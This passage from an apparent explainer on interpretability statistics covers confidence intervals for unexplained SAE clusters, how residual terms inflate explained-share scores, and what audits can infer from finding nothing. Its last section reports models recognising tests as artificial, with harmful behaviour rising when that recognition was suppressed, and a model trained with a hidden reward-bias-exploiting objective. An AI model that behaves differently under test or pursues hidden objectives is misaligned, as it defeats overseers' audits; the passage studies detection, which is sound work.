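Dalvi and colleagues' annotators found no pattern in 36 of 279 clusters, or 12.9%. A different random sample would probably have given a slightly different percentage, and a confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson interval works well for percentages, including those near 0% or 100%. If p is the observed share, n is the sample size and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

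[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.129 and n = 279, this gives (0.1359 ± 0.0399)/1.0138, or about 9.5% to 17.3%. In a layer of 1,000 clusters, that would be 95 to 173 clusters without a recognisable pattern.

The formula assumes the sample is a tiny part of the whole, but the annotators saw more than a quarter of the layer's clusters. Correcting for this narrows the range to about 99 to 166. A simpler formula with the same correction gives the range of roughly 95 to 160 mentioned earlier. None of these ranges accounts for annotators' mistakes.

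Small samples leave much more uncertainty. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a standard SAE with designs that have fewer learned values. Language-model judges labelled 25 latents from each design without being told which design a latent came from, and they could leave a label blank. They labelled all 25 latents from the standard SAE, 96% of those from a moderately reduced version and 84% of those from the smallest. The Wilson interval for the unlabelled share is 0% to 13% for the standard SAE and 6% to 35% for the smallest version, where four latents had no label. These intervals overlap, so 25 latents per design are too few to estimate the difference in unlabelled shares reliably.

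A useful report on the BERT clusters could read: "Three annotators examined 279 clusters sampled at random from 1,000 in the last layer and found no pattern in 36 (12.9%, 95% interval 9.5% to 17.3%). The data exclude closed-class words and words that occurred only once or more than ten times."

### Clusters, tokens and effect on the output

The unexplained share of a layer can vary widely depending on whether a researcher measures it by clusters, tokens or effect on the model's output. Suppose a layer has 1,000 clusters containing 200,000 tokens, and 130 of those clusters, containing 13,000 tokens, are unexplained. The unexplained share is then 13% of clusters but 6.5% of tokens. If the researcher ablates each cluster in turn and adds up the changes in the model's output, the unexplained clusters might account for 30% of the total. All three figures are correct, so a reader needs to know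 which one the researcher is reporting.

How much a study appears to explain depends on what it counts. A language model classified almost none of Specht and colleagues' clusters as unclear, but in the median case 55% of tokens were outside any cluster. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), 3.3% of latents accounted for half of the total activation in the median SAE, and 26.6% accounted for 90%. A researcher who explained just that top 3.3% could report having explained either 3.3% of the latents or half of the activation.

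A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct a representation almost perfectly even when people don't understand its latents. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a task in which a language model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to next. The full SAE reproduced 99.7% of the variation in the relevant representation, but the fifteen latents that the researchers had interpreted as carrying information about names reproduced only 30.7%. The ten most active latents for each input reproduced 84%, so much of the strongest activity lay outside the interpreted group.

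How much a direction varies can be a poor guide to how much it affects the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a direction that varied more than any other at one point in a model but had no function after the first token. A standard SAE used 593 latents for this direction, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Counting the standard SAE's latents would have made the direction seem extremely important.

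A small part of a representation can also have a large effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens. For every token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. The researchers split the vectors for various concepts into a part that a few of these directions could express and a remainder. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the expressible part contained 6% to 7% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the expressible part between two concepts, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

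Calling 93% of the representation unexplained would greatly exaggerate how much of the mechanism for that task was missing. But the lens selects directions by their effect on words, and the task also measured words, so the remaining 93% could matter more for something else, such as grammar.

### How leaving out the remainder raises a score

If researchers discard the clusters they cannot explain and then calculate the share they can explain, the result depends largely on how many they discarded. Atlas had 80,000 clusters before filtering and about 63,000 after. If every remaining cluster received a good label, the success rate would be 100% of the filtered clusters but only about 79% of the original ones. Both figures are useful, but only the second measures how much of the original set the labels cover.

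Steerling-8B makes the remainder visible. Before the model predicts a token, it expresses its final representation as the sum of three parts: known concepts from Atlas, unknown concepts that it learned without labels, and a residual that neither covers. Each part makes a separate contribution to a token's score. The developers measure the share that comes from concepts as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

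Suppose the concepts contribute 5 and 3 to one score and the residual contributes 2. The concepts' share is 8/10, or 80%. If the developers removed the residual, the share would rise to 8/8, or 100%, although nobody would understand the unknown concepts any better. According to the paper, removing the residual raises this measure to 1.0 "by construction". The developers tried removing it but kept it because the model performed worse without it.

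The finished model scored 0.876 on this measure. The measure counts both known and unknown concepts, and the model has about three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, so the score does not mean that people can name the causes of 87.6% of each prediction. In the example, the named share is only 5/10, or 50%. Reporting the three parts separately would show how much of a prediction comes through the model's concepts and how much of that people can name.

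### What laboratories report

Laboratories describe the unexplained part in different ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* collects three results from Anthropic, which appear below with the one from Guide Labs:

| Model | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | Variation in a middle layer that SAEs reproduced | At least 65% |
| An 18-layer model (2025) | Influence on the output that passed only through latents | 61% |
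| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2025) | Prompts for which the researchers found their explanation satisfying | About 25% |
| Steerling-8B (2026) | Share of a token's score that came from known or unknown concepts | 87.6% |

These figures cannot be ranked, because each is a percentage of something different. Even two measures of the same model can change by different amounts. When the researchers replaced separate latents for each layer of the 18-layer model with latents that could act on several layers, the share of influence that passed only through latents rose from 37% to 61%. The other 39% passed through the reconstruction error at some point. A related score, which counts single connections instead of whole paths, rose only from 78% to 80%. One reason may be that the paths became shorter, so each had fewer chances to pass through an error.

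An older result shows why it helps to state both the threshold and the total. Feldhus and Kopf report that researchers used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and that only about 1,000 descriptions (0.3%) scored at least 0.8 for predicting a neuron's activity. As with latents, a low score does not prove that a neuron is meaningless.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes small models with most of their connections removed, which makes their computations easier to follow. The researchers conclude that it would be infeasible to interpret a frontier model fully in this way. They suggest studying a narrower part of such a model's behaviour, which could still support a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use).

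### What an audit can conclude from finding nothing

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes an audit of the model's internal representations. The auditors trained an SAE on a middle layer and, for each set of test prompts, ranked latents by how much their average activation rose between an early version of the model and the final one. Several latents for fake or fictional content became much more active on tests of harmful behaviour, which suggested that the model increasingly recognised these tests as artificial. When the auditors suppressed representations of this kind, harmful behaviour increased in some tests. The auditors had therefore used named latents to find a problem that they could check by intervention.

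The auditors found no latents for deception or secrecy among the changes, but they call their experiments "far from airtight" and this absence of evidence inconclusive. The method ranks latents by how much their activity changed, so a deception latent that was equally active in both versions would not have ranked highly. The audit also relied on automatic labels for most latents. One of the ten latents that rose most on the financial-crime tests is labelled "Japanese characters and specific English words", which names two kinds of token but no common property. Anthropic puts an asterisk on labels that people wrote or corrected, and this one has none.

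An auditor can also miss something that is present by using the wrong layer, SAE size, sparsity setting or dataset, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). An SAE can also learn the right direction without its latent activating when the feature is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment with artificial data in which researchers matched 22 known features almost exactly to directions in an SAE. In a well-trained SAE, two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, up to 17 never did.

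One method can miss a hidden objective that another reveals. Anthropic researchers used the Jacobian lens, which they developed, to examine a model trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. At the start of the model's responses, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the prompt had nothing to do with either. Neither word appeared for the comparison model. An older method, the logit lens, showed neither word in the trained model at the same positions, so an auditor using only that method would have had no sign of the objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant". The Jacobian lens's results are also largely uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and it mainly finds concepts that a single token can express.

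A clean result is more reassuring when the audit is more likely to detect the behaviour in models that have it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous behaviour and that an audit detects it in 40% of them, with no false alarms. Of the 960 models with a clean result, 60 (6.3%) are dangerous, compared with 10% of all models before the audit. If the audit detected 95% of cases, five of the 905 models with a clean result (0.6%) would be dangerous.

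Auditors can estimate this detection rate by training models with known hidden behaviours and measuring what fraction of those behaviours colleagues find without being told what to look for. The estimate may still be too high for behaviours that arise naturally and resemble none of the planted ones. The share of a representation that people can read does not determine the detection rate, because dangerous behaviour may depend mostly on the readable part or mostly on the rest.

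Reading a random sample of latents gives only limited reassurance about the rest. If an auditor reads 1,000 of a million latents and finds none related to deception, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for their share is z²/(n + z²), or about 0.38%. Up to about 3,800 such latents could therefore remain, even if the auditor judged every sampled latent correctly. Even a single one that is active only in rare situations could matter.
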